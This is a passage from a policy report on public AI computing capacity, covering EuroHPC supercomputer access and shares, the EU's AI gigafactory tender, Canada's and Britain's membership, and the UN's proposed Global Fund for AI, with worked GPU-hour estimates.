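If the 1,000-chip machine from the earlier example is mid-range, the EU gets at most 2.15 million of its 6.13 million GPU-hours a year, and the host's side gets at least 3.98 million. A high-end machine with 10,000 chips would supply 61.3 million GPU-hours a year, and the EU could have half of them.

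The 39 states therefore share between a third and a half of each machine. A country without a site depends entirely on this part, while a host has its own hours and can also compete for the common ones. That seems fair to the taxpayers who cover half or more of the cost, but it favours states that can afford to host. A poorer state can instead join a consortium and buy a smaller share. If the Commission agrees, the host may invite new states after it has won the competition, and their contributions do not reduce the EU's share.

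The size of the machine matters too. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours, which is twice the EU's yearly share of the mid-range machine but only 14% of its yearly share of the high-end one. Several mid-range machines in different countries can't easily replace a large one. Spreading machines out brings computing centres to more states and suits many medium-sized jobs better than a few huge jobs.

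### An applicant's route

A ten-person company in Portugal that wants to fine-tune an open model on legal texts, for example, could ask for part of the EU's share, because it is in an EU member state, its purpose is civilian, and the regulation allows small and medium-sized companies to use the machines for their own innovation. Portuguese law and policy determine whether it can also get time from Portugal's share of the machine there.

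The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU)'s *Our Supercomputers* links to two sets of access calls, one for the supercomputers and one for the AI Factories. A company that has never used a supercomputer can first go to its national competence centre, a publicly supported office that offers training and technical help. There are 36 of these centres, according to TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026).

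Calls normally stay open continuously, and peer reviewers assess the applications. The board may set different rules for projects it considers strategic. The EU can also ask EuroHPC's executive director to give direct access for health, climate and other emergencies, or for security and defence. The regulation leaves the size of awards and the deadline for decisions to the board. The deadline may matter more to a start-up than the price, since a competitor can rent chips from a cloud company the same day.

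The Portuguese company would pay nothing, and neither would a university, a public agency or a larger company whose research is funded by Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme. Use is also free for holders of the EU's Seal of Excellence, a label for good proposals that the EU had no money left to fund. Most users must publish what they learn under open-science rules, but small companies doing private work are exempt.

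A large company pays by use for purely commercial jobs, at a fee that the board bases on market prices. The income goes towards EuroHPC's running costs. These sales may take up no more than 20% of the EU's share of a machine, or at most 10% of all hours on a high-end machine and 7% on a mid-range one. EuroHPC therefore subsidises research and small firms, but gives big companies little reason to leave their cloud provider.

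If the company needs 290 GPU-hours, as in the earlier fine-tuning example, the EU's share of the 1,000-chip machine could serve about 7,400 such applicants in a year. For such a small job, writing the application and adapting the software could easily cost more than the computing time.

The regulation also requires the data needed to assess these arrangements. Each host has to send the board an audit report and data on the previous year's use by 31 January. The board monitors how the EU's hours are divided between countries and types of user, and can change the allocation or offer extra training where a group falls behind. The Commission has to evaluate EuroHPC with independent experts. The split by type of user is the most useful figure for AI policy, because a machine in full use may be running climate simulations rather than AI work.

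### The machines so far

EuroHPC bought its first eight machines under the 2018 law. The three largest, LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain, were designed for at least 10¹⁷ operations a second. The other five are in Slovenia, Luxembourg, Bulgaria, Czechia and Portugal. Supercomputer rankings measure speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which is slower and more precise than the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, so these speeds can't be converted directly into H100-equivalents.

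JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, is the first European exascale machine, meaning it can exceed 10¹⁸ operations a second. EUbusiness puts the joint investment by the EU and Germany at €500 million, so under the 50% rule the EU's part is at most €250 million. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that JUPITER was still ranked among the world's ten most powerful systems in November 2026. The second exascale machine, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027.

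EuroHPC has delivered more than any of the summit declarations, but later than planned. The 2021 regulation projected exascale computing between 2022 and 2024, and JUPITER opened only in 2025. Such delays matter because a machine of fixed size quickly becomes smaller relative to the market.

The total of 14 supercomputers may include machines on order, because McLauchlan and TechSpot do not separate these from machines in service. The first eight plus JUPITER make only nine. The Commission names further sites in Greece, Hungary, Ireland and Poland.

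### From scientific computing to AI Factories

EuroHPC began as a programme for scientific computing. The 2021 law extended the programme, increased its budget, and added quantum computers, exascale machines and a common entry point for users. Artificial intelligence appeared in the law mostly as one application among several, alongside weather forecasting and drug design.

That changed quickly after the chatbot boom. The Commission proposed an amendment in January 2024, and the Council adopted it on 17 June. The European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* places the amendment in the context of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to EuroHPC JU (2024), the new AI Factories would support users who want to train models in Europe, including start-ups, other companies, universities and public bodies.

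An AI factory does not need a new machine. The Commission's draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)29*, would let it use either a supercomputer designed mainly for training large general-purpose models or an AI section of another system. JUPITER is to serve the AI Factory at Jülich. The 19 factories and 14 supercomputers therefore overlap, and adding them together would count some machines twice.

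There are also 13 AI Factory Antennas, national support centres that connect local users remotely to a partner factory's supercomputer. They let a country take part without buying its own machine. Its users get advice locally but still have to compete for computing time abroad. For countries with few AI developers, this is probably better than buying a supercomputer, because chips age quickly and a machine needs many users to keep it busy.

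In January 2026 a further amendment extended EuroHPC's mandate to AI gigafactories, much larger data centres that public and private investors are to finance together.

### Canada joins

Canada became the 39th participating state on 30 October 2026, at a summit with the EU in Montréal. Its membership is a good test of how far a European scheme can open to countries outside Europe, because Canada is rich, friendly to the EU and on another continent.

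A country outside the EU can apply only if it has an agreement to take part in Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme as an associated country. Canada qualified through Horizon Europe, which it joined in 2024. Its agreement covers only Pillar II, which funds collaborative research, according to UKRO's *Canada Joins Horizon Europe Programme*. An applicant then accepts EuroHPC's statutes in writing and explains how its national supercomputing strategy fits in. The board decides whether the new member would add enough value. If the board could not reach consensus, approval required votes from the EU and at least 19 of the 38 states then voting.

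**What Canada pays.** The regulation sets no entry fee. A new member must contribute, but the states decide among themselves how to match the EU's money, and each estimates every year how much it will put into research projects. Much of Canada's cost may therefore be grants to Canadian teams. TechSpot's article on the deal mentions neither a Canadian payment nor a date for the first Canadian computing jobs.

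**What Canadians can use.** The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) promises researchers, innovators and businesses access to JUPITER. McLauchlan says more cautiously that they will be able to apply for access. They compete for the EU's share of JUPITER's computing hours, which is at most half, and Germany keeps the rest. EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026) describes the offer more broadly, as access to EuroHPC's supercomputing, AI and quantum resources.

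These descriptions may differ for a legal reason. Under the 2021 regulation, machines acquired after 2020 are open to users from any country associated with Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme. For older machines, such as LUMI and Leonardo, the country must have been associated with Horizon 2020, the previous research programme, and Canada was not. In justified cases, the board can still admit users from anywhere in the world to those machines, including Canadians.

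Read literally, the same rule opened JUPITER to Canadians before Canada joined EuroHPC, because it refers to association with Horizon Europe, not EuroHPC membership. Canada's partial association may not have been enough in practice. If it was, Canadians already had the right to use JUPITER, and membership adds a vote and better access to joint research projects.

Canada can't host a EuroHPC supercomputer, because the law reserves the sites for EU member states. It has no vote on where new machines go. It has about 1.3% of the votes on access rules (one thirty-ninth of half). To get a guaranteed share of a machine, it would have to join an EU host's consortium and help pay.

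Canada is also building its own public AI supercomputer, under a programme worth 890 million Canadian dollars. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, told McLauchlan that the machine could become part of the European network. Under the 2021 rules, Canada could link it to the network voluntarily and keep ownership. This would give Europeans something in return, which matters because the regulation bases cooperation with outside countries mainly on reciprocity.

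Canada joined only 14 months before the normal deadline for EuroHPC's last tenders and grant competitions, and its place in the next Horizon Europe programme is still under negotiation. Solomon called the agreement "access to a compute power no one can build alone", but Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Politico that it does not reduce dependence on the United States.

### Britain and the other non-EU members

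Britain joined in 2024, after losing access to EU research programmes through Brexit. UKRO's *UK Joins the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* says membership brings an enhanced share of the Horizon-funded part, "worth £770 million from 2021-2027". That is roughly the €900 million that Horizon Europe puts into EuroHPC, so the figure is the total, not Britain's portion. British teams must compete with everyone else for grants from it.

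Data Center Dynamics reported that Britain would also have access to EuroHPC's supercomputers. Britain's legal basis for using JUPITER and other newer machines is the same as Canada's. The basis for using the older ones is less clear, because it took part in Horizon 2020 first as a member state and then under its withdrawal agreement, not as an associated country.

| Right under the 2021 rules | EU member states | Britain | Canada |
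|---|---|---|---|
| Host a EuroHPC supercomputer | Yes | No | No |
| Vote on new machines and sites | Yes | No | No |
| Vote on access rules and fees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apply for the EU's hours on newer machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apply for the EU's hours on older machines | Yes | Unclear | Only by exception |
| Buy a share through a host's consortium | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Norway and Iceland have been ordinary members since the 2021 law, whereas Switzerland, Turkey, Montenegro and North Macedonia could take part only while associated with a relevant EU programme. Depending on research agreements is a weakness for non-EU members, because they can lose their place over an unrelated dispute. The law reduces this risk slightly by letting a state that helped pay for one of the older machines keep its vote on that machine after dropping out.

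Membership has still grown steadily. EuroHPC JU announced Albania as the 36th participating state, and Israel is now a member too. EuroHPC has also signed a letter of intent with RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, which is a much looser arrangement than membership. But every full member so far is either in the EU or has a research agreement with it, and most countries in the Compute Desert have no such agreement.

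### Linking machines without buying them together

European researchers also share computers that no common body owns. The EGI Federation, which grew out of the computing network for CERN's particle collider in 2010, connects national computing centres and serves more than 160,000 researchers. Its members keep their machines, and EGI provides the common logins, usage accounts, security monitoring and user support that let outsiders use them.

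The EGI federation is still small for AI. *AI in the EGI e-infrastructure* (Sipos, Andreozzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it links GPUs from seven sites. One earlier project ran image-analysis tools on cloud computers in Spain, Portugal, Turkey and Ireland, and an ocean observatory has used a model from that project since August 2023 to identify fish in underwater video. Another project tuned models on Vega, the EuroHPC machine in Slovenia, so some users already work across EGI and EuroHPC.

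EGI's newest service gives researchers shared access to AI models that are already running. A university in Czechia and a research institute in Hungary offer six models through a single gateway, which handles logins and quotas and sends each request to the right site. One is Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires 18 H100 chips. Hundreds of researchers can use the same copy, which few university departments could justify running for themselves.

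Sipos and colleagues, who work for the EGI Foundation and so have an interest in the matter, suggest that AI Factories train and fine-tune large models, while EGI's members adapt them to particular sciences and keep them running for years. They argue that scientists now rarely need to start by training a model, and that "a few GPUs now do what once took a cluster". If they are right, many EuroHPC applicants need a small, permanent service more than a large award that ends after some months.

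They also identify two obstacles to cross-border sharing. Few well-defined jobs need machines in several countries, apart from cases such as medical data that can't leave its home country, and nobody has found a lasting way to pay for foreign users. National governments fund the machines for their own researchers, and European project grants cover much of the cooperation until they run out. EuroHPC avoids the funding problem by buying its share of computing hours in advance.

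## Europe's AI gigafactories: public money in privately run data centres

EuroHPC's supercomputers are funded mostly with public money, which limits their size. For the much larger AI gigafactories, the EU wants private investors to build the data centres and public authorities to be their first big customers. By early December 2026 the plan had a law, a budget for its first phase and an open tender, but EuroHPC had not yet selected any sites.

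### Why the EU wanted larger sites

The largest AI Factories will have up to 25,000 advanced AI chips, enough only for "middle-range" models according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025). The Commission expected the next frontier models to need at least three to four times as many. A site with 75,000 H100-equivalents could train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in about two and a half days, compared with nearly eight on JUPITER.

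The Commission also wrote of models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, which is harder to believe. Training a model with 100 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 100,000 H100 chips about seven years, assuming six operations per parameter per token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation proportionally. If the fraction were one in thirty, training would take about three months, but one customer would need the whole machine for that time.

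The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the change too narrow to need one. It called the change the only way to fulfil a promise that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had made at the Paris summit in February 2025. An assessment would probably have had to estimate how many European users need machines of this size, which has since become the main point of dispute.

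### Who builds, who pays and who may bid

The amendment to EuroHPC's regulation took effect on 20 January 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). It allowed public support either as money towards the computing equipment or as a commitment to buy computing time in advance. The tender that followed in July uses only the purchase commitment. The winning consortium finances, builds and runs the site. Public authorities pay for computing time over five years, starting when the site opens, but get no stake in the hardware.

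The EU's payments can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. EuroHPC JU's answers to bidders' questions define this equipment as chips, memory, storage, networking, racks, cooling and software, but not the building or general utilities. One or more participating states must at least match the EU's money, so public purchases normally come to about 34% of the equipment cost. A state's commitment is binding if a site on its territory wins, and lapses if none does. States without a site can still buy computing time at a site in another state.

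The tender has two lots. The table combines the figures in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) with the participating countries listed in Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* (2026).

| Terms for each site | Lot 1: medium-scale | Lot 2: large-scale |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
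| Minimum H100-equivalents, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money, first phase (firm) | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money, second phase (not yet budgeted) | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Participating countries | Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |

Eight more states, including Sweden and Ireland, contribute money to the first lot. The JUPITER supercomputer already has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. The EU has set the opening size of four of its seven gigafactories at 25,000 chips, a number it had judged too few.

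All sites must be in the EU. An EU company controlled by EU owners must lead each consortium, but companies from any OECD country, including the United States, may join as partners. A site can be split between countries if one location reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents in the second phase, which is enough for big training runs.

A Public Governance Body will oversee each site. Major changes of ownership or purpose will need its approval, as will any access by foreign users that raises security concerns. EuroHPC's governing board chooses the winners with the help of independent experts. EuroHPC told governments not to discuss future bids with particular consortia, but there seems to be little separation between government and bidder in Spain, where the national government is a member of the consortium.

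### What a €4 billion site would give the public

A hypothetical medium-scale site costs €4 billion, including €3 billion for computing equipment. The 17% cap would allow the EU to spend €510 million, but the limit for this lot is €500 million. The host state matches the €500 million, bringing public spending to €1 billion, a quarter of the site's cost. The consortium still has to raise the full €4 billion itself because the public payments only start once the site is running.

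Bidders quote an hourly price for each type of chip, so the public share of the machine depends on that price. With 75,000 H100-equivalents in use 70% of the time, the site supplies 460 million GPU-hours a year, or 2.3 billion over five years. Dividing €4 billion by those hours gives €1.74 each, before electricity, staff and interest. At an assumed price of €2.50:

€1 billion ÷ €2.50 = 400 million GPU-hours over five years

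That is 80 million hours a year, or about 17% of the supply. The share would be 22% at €2 an hour and 11% at €4. Under EuroHPC's older rules, paying a quarter of a machine's lifetime cost buys a quarter of its time. Getting a sixth of the hours for a quarter of the building cost is not necessarily a worse deal, since the hourly price also covers electricity and staff.

However, only the first phase is certain. If the project stopped there, the EU and the host state would spend €200 million between them for 16 million GPU-hours a year, about a tenth of what 25,000 chips supply. The 10,000-chip EuroHPC machine in the earlier example would give public programmes almost four times as many hours, but it would cost them much more.

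Sixteen million hours is enough to train the 70-billion-parameter model three times a year, but perhaps not quickly. The public hours are scheduled alongside commercial jobs, and the consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide a large undivided block when a public user needs one. Half of the public time at medium-scale sites, and 40% at large-scale sites, goes to ready-made AI services rather than training. These services, such as access to models that are already running, are for public administrations and small companies.

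According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the gigafactories will serve public and private users in EuroHPC's participating states, which now include Canada. Each state decides how to distribute the computing time it buys.

### From 76 proposals to an open tender

Von der Leyen originally planned three to five sites with 100,000 chips each. An informal call for ideas closed in June 2025 with 76 responses, according to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen later said the responses proposed more than €230 billion of investment in total, according to *EU to open call for AI gigafactories in early 2026* (2025). That averages €3 billion per proposal, below the tender's minimum site cost of €4–5 billion.

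The formal call was then delayed repeatedly. A draft EuroHPC JU presentation listed it for the last quarter of 2025, and the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* listed it for the first quarter of 2026. The call opened on 30 July 2026, with bids due on 12 November.

In October the deadline moved to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) linked the extension to the lack of any bids, but that is weak evidence of poor interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and consortia usually submit large bids at the last moment. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium-scale sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory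 Consortia* (2026). At the end of November it moved the deadline for large-scale sites to 30 December to give bidders time to prepare their proposals, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported. The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027, and they must open their sites within 18 months of signing their contracts.

Several groups have said they will bid:

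- Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*. They have not chosen the Swedish location.
- Spain's consortium includes the governments of Spain and Catalonia, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing.
- Portugal is offering Sines, a deep-water port with subsea cables, and up to €200 million for computing time. German investors are interested but worry about bureaucracy, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

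France has promised to buy €100 million of computing time for government offices, researchers and hospitals from a site on its territory. Romania also has a consortium, but Lockwood describes it as lacking a clear industrial leader. The country was not among the 18 states that had signed up to the joint purchase when the call opened.

In November 2026 von der Leyen was still describing seven sites costing about €30 billion. The EU and its member states are supposed to provide €10 billion, and private investors €20 billion. The EU has committed only €1 billion, which the states have to match, so firm public money amounts to about 7% of the total. The other €4 billion expected from the EU depends on a successor to EuroHPC and on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which governments have not agreed on.

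The headline figure of €30 billion may also be too low. To receive the full €5 billion from the EU under the 17% cap, the seven sites would have to spend €29.4 billion on computing equipment alone, and the buildings and power supply would cost extra. Either the sites will cost more than €30 billion or the EU will pay less than €5 billion.

Stan (2026) writes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the sites would more than double the EU's AI compute. Europe's share of the world total would still be small. At their minimum sizes, the sites would total 600,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of what OpenAI uses and 1.4% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. That share will be smaller by the time the second phase opens.

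### Whether Europeans will use them

Critics doubt that European users need this much compute. Sipos and colleagues observe that scientists now rarely have to train a model from scratch, which supports this doubt. The 76 responses that the Commission can cite came from companies and regions that wanted to build data centres, so they show little about who would rent the chips.

The tender tests demand by requiring bidders to show letters of intent or contracts from future customers, but these customers don't have to be European. Large American cloud companies can take much of the capacity and resell it under their own rules, while remaining exempt from most of the site's conditions on European control. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the customers big enough to make the sites viable will probably include the companies whose dominance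 the policy is meant to reduce. In Europe's ordinary data-centre market, operators already lease much of their new space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts repay the investment faster.

AI chips are scarce enough that a well-run site should find tenants, so idle machines are probably not the main danger. The greater risk is that Europeans will get little computing time beyond the public share.

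KI Bundesverband (2026), a German association of AI companies, had already asked EuroHPC in March to exclude consortia dominated by non-European cloud companies and to give European users priority. Requiring an EU-controlled company to lead each consortium partly meets the first request. On the second, bidders need only provide a timetable for widening their customer base to more of Europe's AI sector.

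### Power and American chips

In the second phase, a large-scale site needs 150 megawatts for its computers and a medium-scale site needs 120. All seven sites together would need 930 megawatts. EuroHPC requires bidders to prove that they have enough power and scores them on it. This keeps out sites with no realistic grid connection, but it doesn't lead to new power lines. Building in phases helps more, because a medium-scale site can open with 15 to 30 megawatts, which is much easier to find within 18 months.

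Dependence on American hardware is a harder objection to answer. The Commission justifies the programme partly by Europe's reliance on other countries, which supply over 80% of its key digital products and services, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). Yet the Commission signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to help the winning consortia get chips. Bidders are encouraged, but not required, to add European chips in the second phase. They should also have European-controlled software running by the fourth year of operation, when the first five-year public contract is nearly over.

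In the tender, "sovereignty" mostly means control over data, staff and operations. The tender's rules on these could stop a foreign court from reading a hospital's files. They would not help if the American government restricted chip exports, though chips already installed would keep working.

### Who carries the risk

Open Future describes the public purchase as guaranteed demand for a private business, and the tender promises operators "significant financial security". Investors still carry the larger risk because they pay for construction, and public payments start only after the site passes a technical audit. If a consortium runs out of money during construction, taxpayers lose time but little money. In the worked example, investors also have to sell more than four-fifths of the hours themselves.

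The public side's main risk is overpaying. It commits for five years in a market where computing gets cheaper quickly, so a price that looks like a discount in 2028 could be well above the market rate by 2032. EuroHPC has limited this risk for the second phase by capping the price for the same amount of computing at the original offer. But the cap doesn't require the price to fall with the market, and a guaranteed purchase probably means paying for hours that nobody uses.

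## The United Nations proposal for a Global Fund for AI

The United Nations has proposed a Global Fund for AI for the countries with the least compute. Most of these countries have no access to European schemes, which buy compute mainly for Europeans. The fund would be voluntary and pooled, and it would give every country a basic level of AI capacity, including some compute. A UN advisory group suggested it in September 2024. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, presented a design in July 2025 and a target of $3 billion in February 2026, but as of early December 2026 the fund was still only a proposal.

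### The Advisory Body's two recommendations on compute

UN Secretary-General António Guterres formed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence in October 2023. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, but spoke only for themselves. Two of the seven recommendations in its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), deal with compute. The report notes that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters was in a developing country, though the ranking it used is only a rough guide to AI compute because most of the machines listed have no GPUs. About 70 experts rated 13 barriers to using AI in poorer countries, and put lack of compute second, just behind weak technological infrastructure.

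The Advisory Body recommended a network of UN-affiliated centres, ideally one or two in each region, that would offer trainers, data and computing time to researchers and social entrepreneurs. It called this a "distributed-CERN" because countries would link their own machines instead of building one laboratory. Many large clusters have idle hours because their owners sized them for peak demand, and a new UN office for AI would help broker those hours. The members expected difficulty in running the same software on different kinds of hardware and in preserving the priority of urgent jobs such as weather forecasts.

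The other recommendation was the fund, which would "put a floor under the AI divide". The members thought it unrealistic to promise compute that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get. They suggested a shared machine for training small and medium-sized models, such as one that advises farmers in their own language. Users would book time on it and pay reasonable fees towards its upkeep. Developers could also use it to fine-tune open models on local data. The fund would also pay for datasets that no company has a commercial reason to build.

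The Advisory Body cites a company in the global South that spent $70 million renting chips for a three-month training run, and says that owning them would have cost many times less. That can only be true if the owner keeps the chips in use for years. An H100 cost $34,000 at release, so renting one for three months costs more than buying it only if the rent is above about $15 an hour. The example is therefore a better argument for sharing chips than for owning them, since a second team can use them when the first has finished.

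### What governments asked for

In the same month, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. It supports international partnerships that widen access to compute, open models and training data. Its wording on funding is much more cautious. In paragraph 63, member states ask the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for building AI capacity, and to take the Advisory Body's idea of a fund into account.

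Governments had therefore asked for a list of options but had not agreed to create a fund. The United Nations web page that tracks the request, *Objective 5.9*, marks the task as completed because Guterres submitted his report.

### Five tiers of countries

In that report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025, A/79/966), Guterres sorted countries into five tiers of "AI maturity", because a country usually needs a working digital economy to borrow or attract investors.

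| Tier | Typical compute | Most suitable money |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Very little, with unstable power and internet | Aid, philanthropy, the country's own budget |
| 1: AI experimenters | Basic machines in universities or government bodies | Aid, philanthropy, the country's own budget |
| 2: AI ready | National data centres or mid-sized clusters | Development loans, mixed public and private finance |
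| 3: AI-enabled | National platforms and advanced cloud services | Development loans, mixed public and private finance |
| 4: AI developers | Enough to train large general-purpose models | Private shares and debt |

The fund would focus on countries in tier 0, and on those in tier 1 where appropriate. Guterres expected these to be mostly least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states, three overlapping groups with 92 members in all.

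A tier 0 country would receive help to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", which consists of a minimum level of skills, compute, data and models, plus a national AI strategy and some international cooperation. The compute would be a small amount of local hardware, supplemented by cloud services. With this capacity, a ministry could test a few uses of AI, a university could train students on real systems, and officials would know enough to write laws and take part in negotiations on standards.

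The report doesn't specify the number of chips or GPU-hours this would take. According to the report, the minimum is likely to be similar everywhere at first, though Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and Ethiopia more than 130 million. One small cluster and one national AI centre might be a sensible start in both countries, but the cost of training enough people surely depends on population.

The lack of a national AI strategy may be a more immediate obstacle than the lack of hardware. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

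### Who would run the fund

Guterres modelled the fund on the trust funds through which several donors already pay for UN development work. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other stakeholders, including recipients' representatives, would take the main decisions. Independent technical panels would assess applications, and an administrative agent would handle the money. A separate advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say and guard against too much commercial influence.

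The proposal does not specify how the committee would vote, whereas the law governing EuroHPC sets out its voting rules in detail. If donors held most of the votes, recipients would have little protection if a few donor governments changed their priorities. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which the report offers as a model, has both donor and recipient governments on its board.

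That health fund also ties payments to results. An AI fund could do the same, releasing each instalment when a country reaches an agreed milestone. If the milestone were delivery of a cluster, the fund would reward projects like the one Shikoh Gitau described in New Delhi, where the computers were still switched off three years later. Paying for the GPU-hours that local teams use would avoid this, but a country with frequent power cuts might wait a long time for its money. The report keeps ordinary grants as an option for tier 0 because they are more predictable.

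Contributions and decisions would be public, but financial reports would show only overall spending, so outsiders might not be able to tell how much went to compute.

An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would help a first group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. The fund would have a limited life and an exit strategy. For comparison, the health fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, or nearly $3 billion a year.

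Existing UN funds could in principle serve the same purpose as a Global Fund for AI, but the Advisory Body argued that they have little AI expertise, struggle to raise private money and can't always pay governments directly. Its report also warns that another fund could duplicate administration and cause the kind of fragmentation that climate funds have suffered.

### Where the money would come from

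Voluntary contributions from governments and foundations would be the "backbone" of the fund. Guterres proposed supplementing them with several other sources, but most of these have a weakness when used to buy computing power.

Under a proposed voluntary levy, a group of large technology platforms would donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Raising $3 billion in one year would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's annual economic output, at the lower. The precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. Airlines had to collect that charge in the countries that adopted it, whereas a technology company could decline to donate and would have little reason to pay if its competitors didn't. The report also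 suggests small donations from cryptocurrency exchanges on the same principle.

Gavi, the vaccine alliance, gets some of its money early through bonds. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank turns the pledges into bonds, and investors' money goes to Gavi at once. The donors' yearly payments then repay the investors. This arrangement nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. If donors promised an AI fund $200 million a year for 15 years and investors wanted 4% interest, the bonds would raise about $2.2 billion immediately, and the donors would pay $3 billion in total.

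Bonds raise money early, which is valuable for vaccines because a child vaccinated now stays protected. Guterres thought bonds would suit data centres too. They make more sense for power lines, buildings and cables than for the chips inside data centres, which would be obsolete long before the donors had finished paying.

In a debt swap, a creditor government would cancel some of a country's debt if the country spent the same amount on AI. The swap could set milestones, such as a minimum amount of compute or number of trained specialists. A country that had $50 million of debt cancelled would still have to find $50 million in its own budget. If it could never have repaid the debt, the swap would give it a new obligation rather than relief.

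Development banks could lend alongside the fund's grants, and they have experience with both the recipient countries and infrastructure finance. But a small public cluster that serves students and ministries earns almost nothing with which to repay a loan. The report concludes that most commercial finance becomes realistic only after a country has secured the minimum.

In a year when a $60 billion African AI fund was announced, Guterres observed that several recent AI funding announcements had no clear source of money. His proposed Global Fund for AI also lacked one, and the suggestions above would not change that without a first group of donors.

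### Matching donated compute with countries

Two further parts of the plan could start without the fund. One is a coordination platform that would not distribute money. Existing funders would use it to share their upcoming projects every quarter, agree on common measures of success and look for gaps.

The other is a mechanism for matching in-kind contributions, such as donated machine time, credits, training or data, with countries' needs. Companies would offer services at cost or below the market price in exchange for access to new markets and skilled workers. A country would state what it needs, and the mechanism would match it with a suitable offer. For example, a cloud company might offer 100,000 GPU-hours that expire in a year, and a health ministry might ask for 5,000 of them to adapt a model to a local language. Support would have to fit the country's AI strategy. This condition would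 be hard to apply in the many poor countries that have no such strategy.

In-kind donations are hard to value, because a company may count idle computing hours at the list price. If such donations counted towards the $3 billion, a large part of the fund could be hours that nobody had asked for. The United Nations report proposes that recipients make the requests, which would reduce this risk, but it has no rule for pricing donations.

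Exchanging cheap compute for market access is more troubling, because the UN would be helping companies gain customers who may find it hard to switch providers. The exchange would be fairer if several providers made offers and software could move between them.

### What $3 billion would buy

Guterres has not specified what share of the fund would go to compute. Suppose it is a third, and that an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, an assumed price in a market where prices vary with the chip and the contract:

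$3 billion × ⅓ ÷ $2.50 = 400 million GPU-hours

Over four years that is 100 million GPU-hours a year, or about 11,400 chips rented around the clock. This would be less than 0.03% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. Other assumptions change the total as follows:

| Share of $3 billion spent on compute | At $2 an hour | At $2.50 an hour | At $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 million GPU-hours | 120 million | 75 million |
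| One-third | 500 million | 400 million | 250 million |
| 50% | 750 million | 600 million | 375 million |

With an initial commitment of $1 billion, each figure would be a third as large.

If the 92 countries shared 100 million hours equally, each would get almost 1.1 million a year. That is enough for 1,000 fine-tuning jobs the size of the earlier example, plus 45 copies of the 70-billion-parameter model running all year. Training the same model from scratch would take slightly more than four years of a country's whole allocation. The money could therefore give countries a useful minimum of computing power, as the Advisory Body intended, but not enough to reach tier 4.

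It may be more compute than the recipients could use at first. Gitau's index put Africa's demand at 2.5 million GPU-hours a year. At $2.50 an hour, meeting all of it for four years would cost $25 million, less than 1% of the fund. Demand would probably grow once compute was available, but the comparison suggests that electricity, internet connections and salaries would make up most of the cost of a "minimum irreducible capacity", and that a donor funding only compute could do a lot with a small sum.

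### The network of national centres

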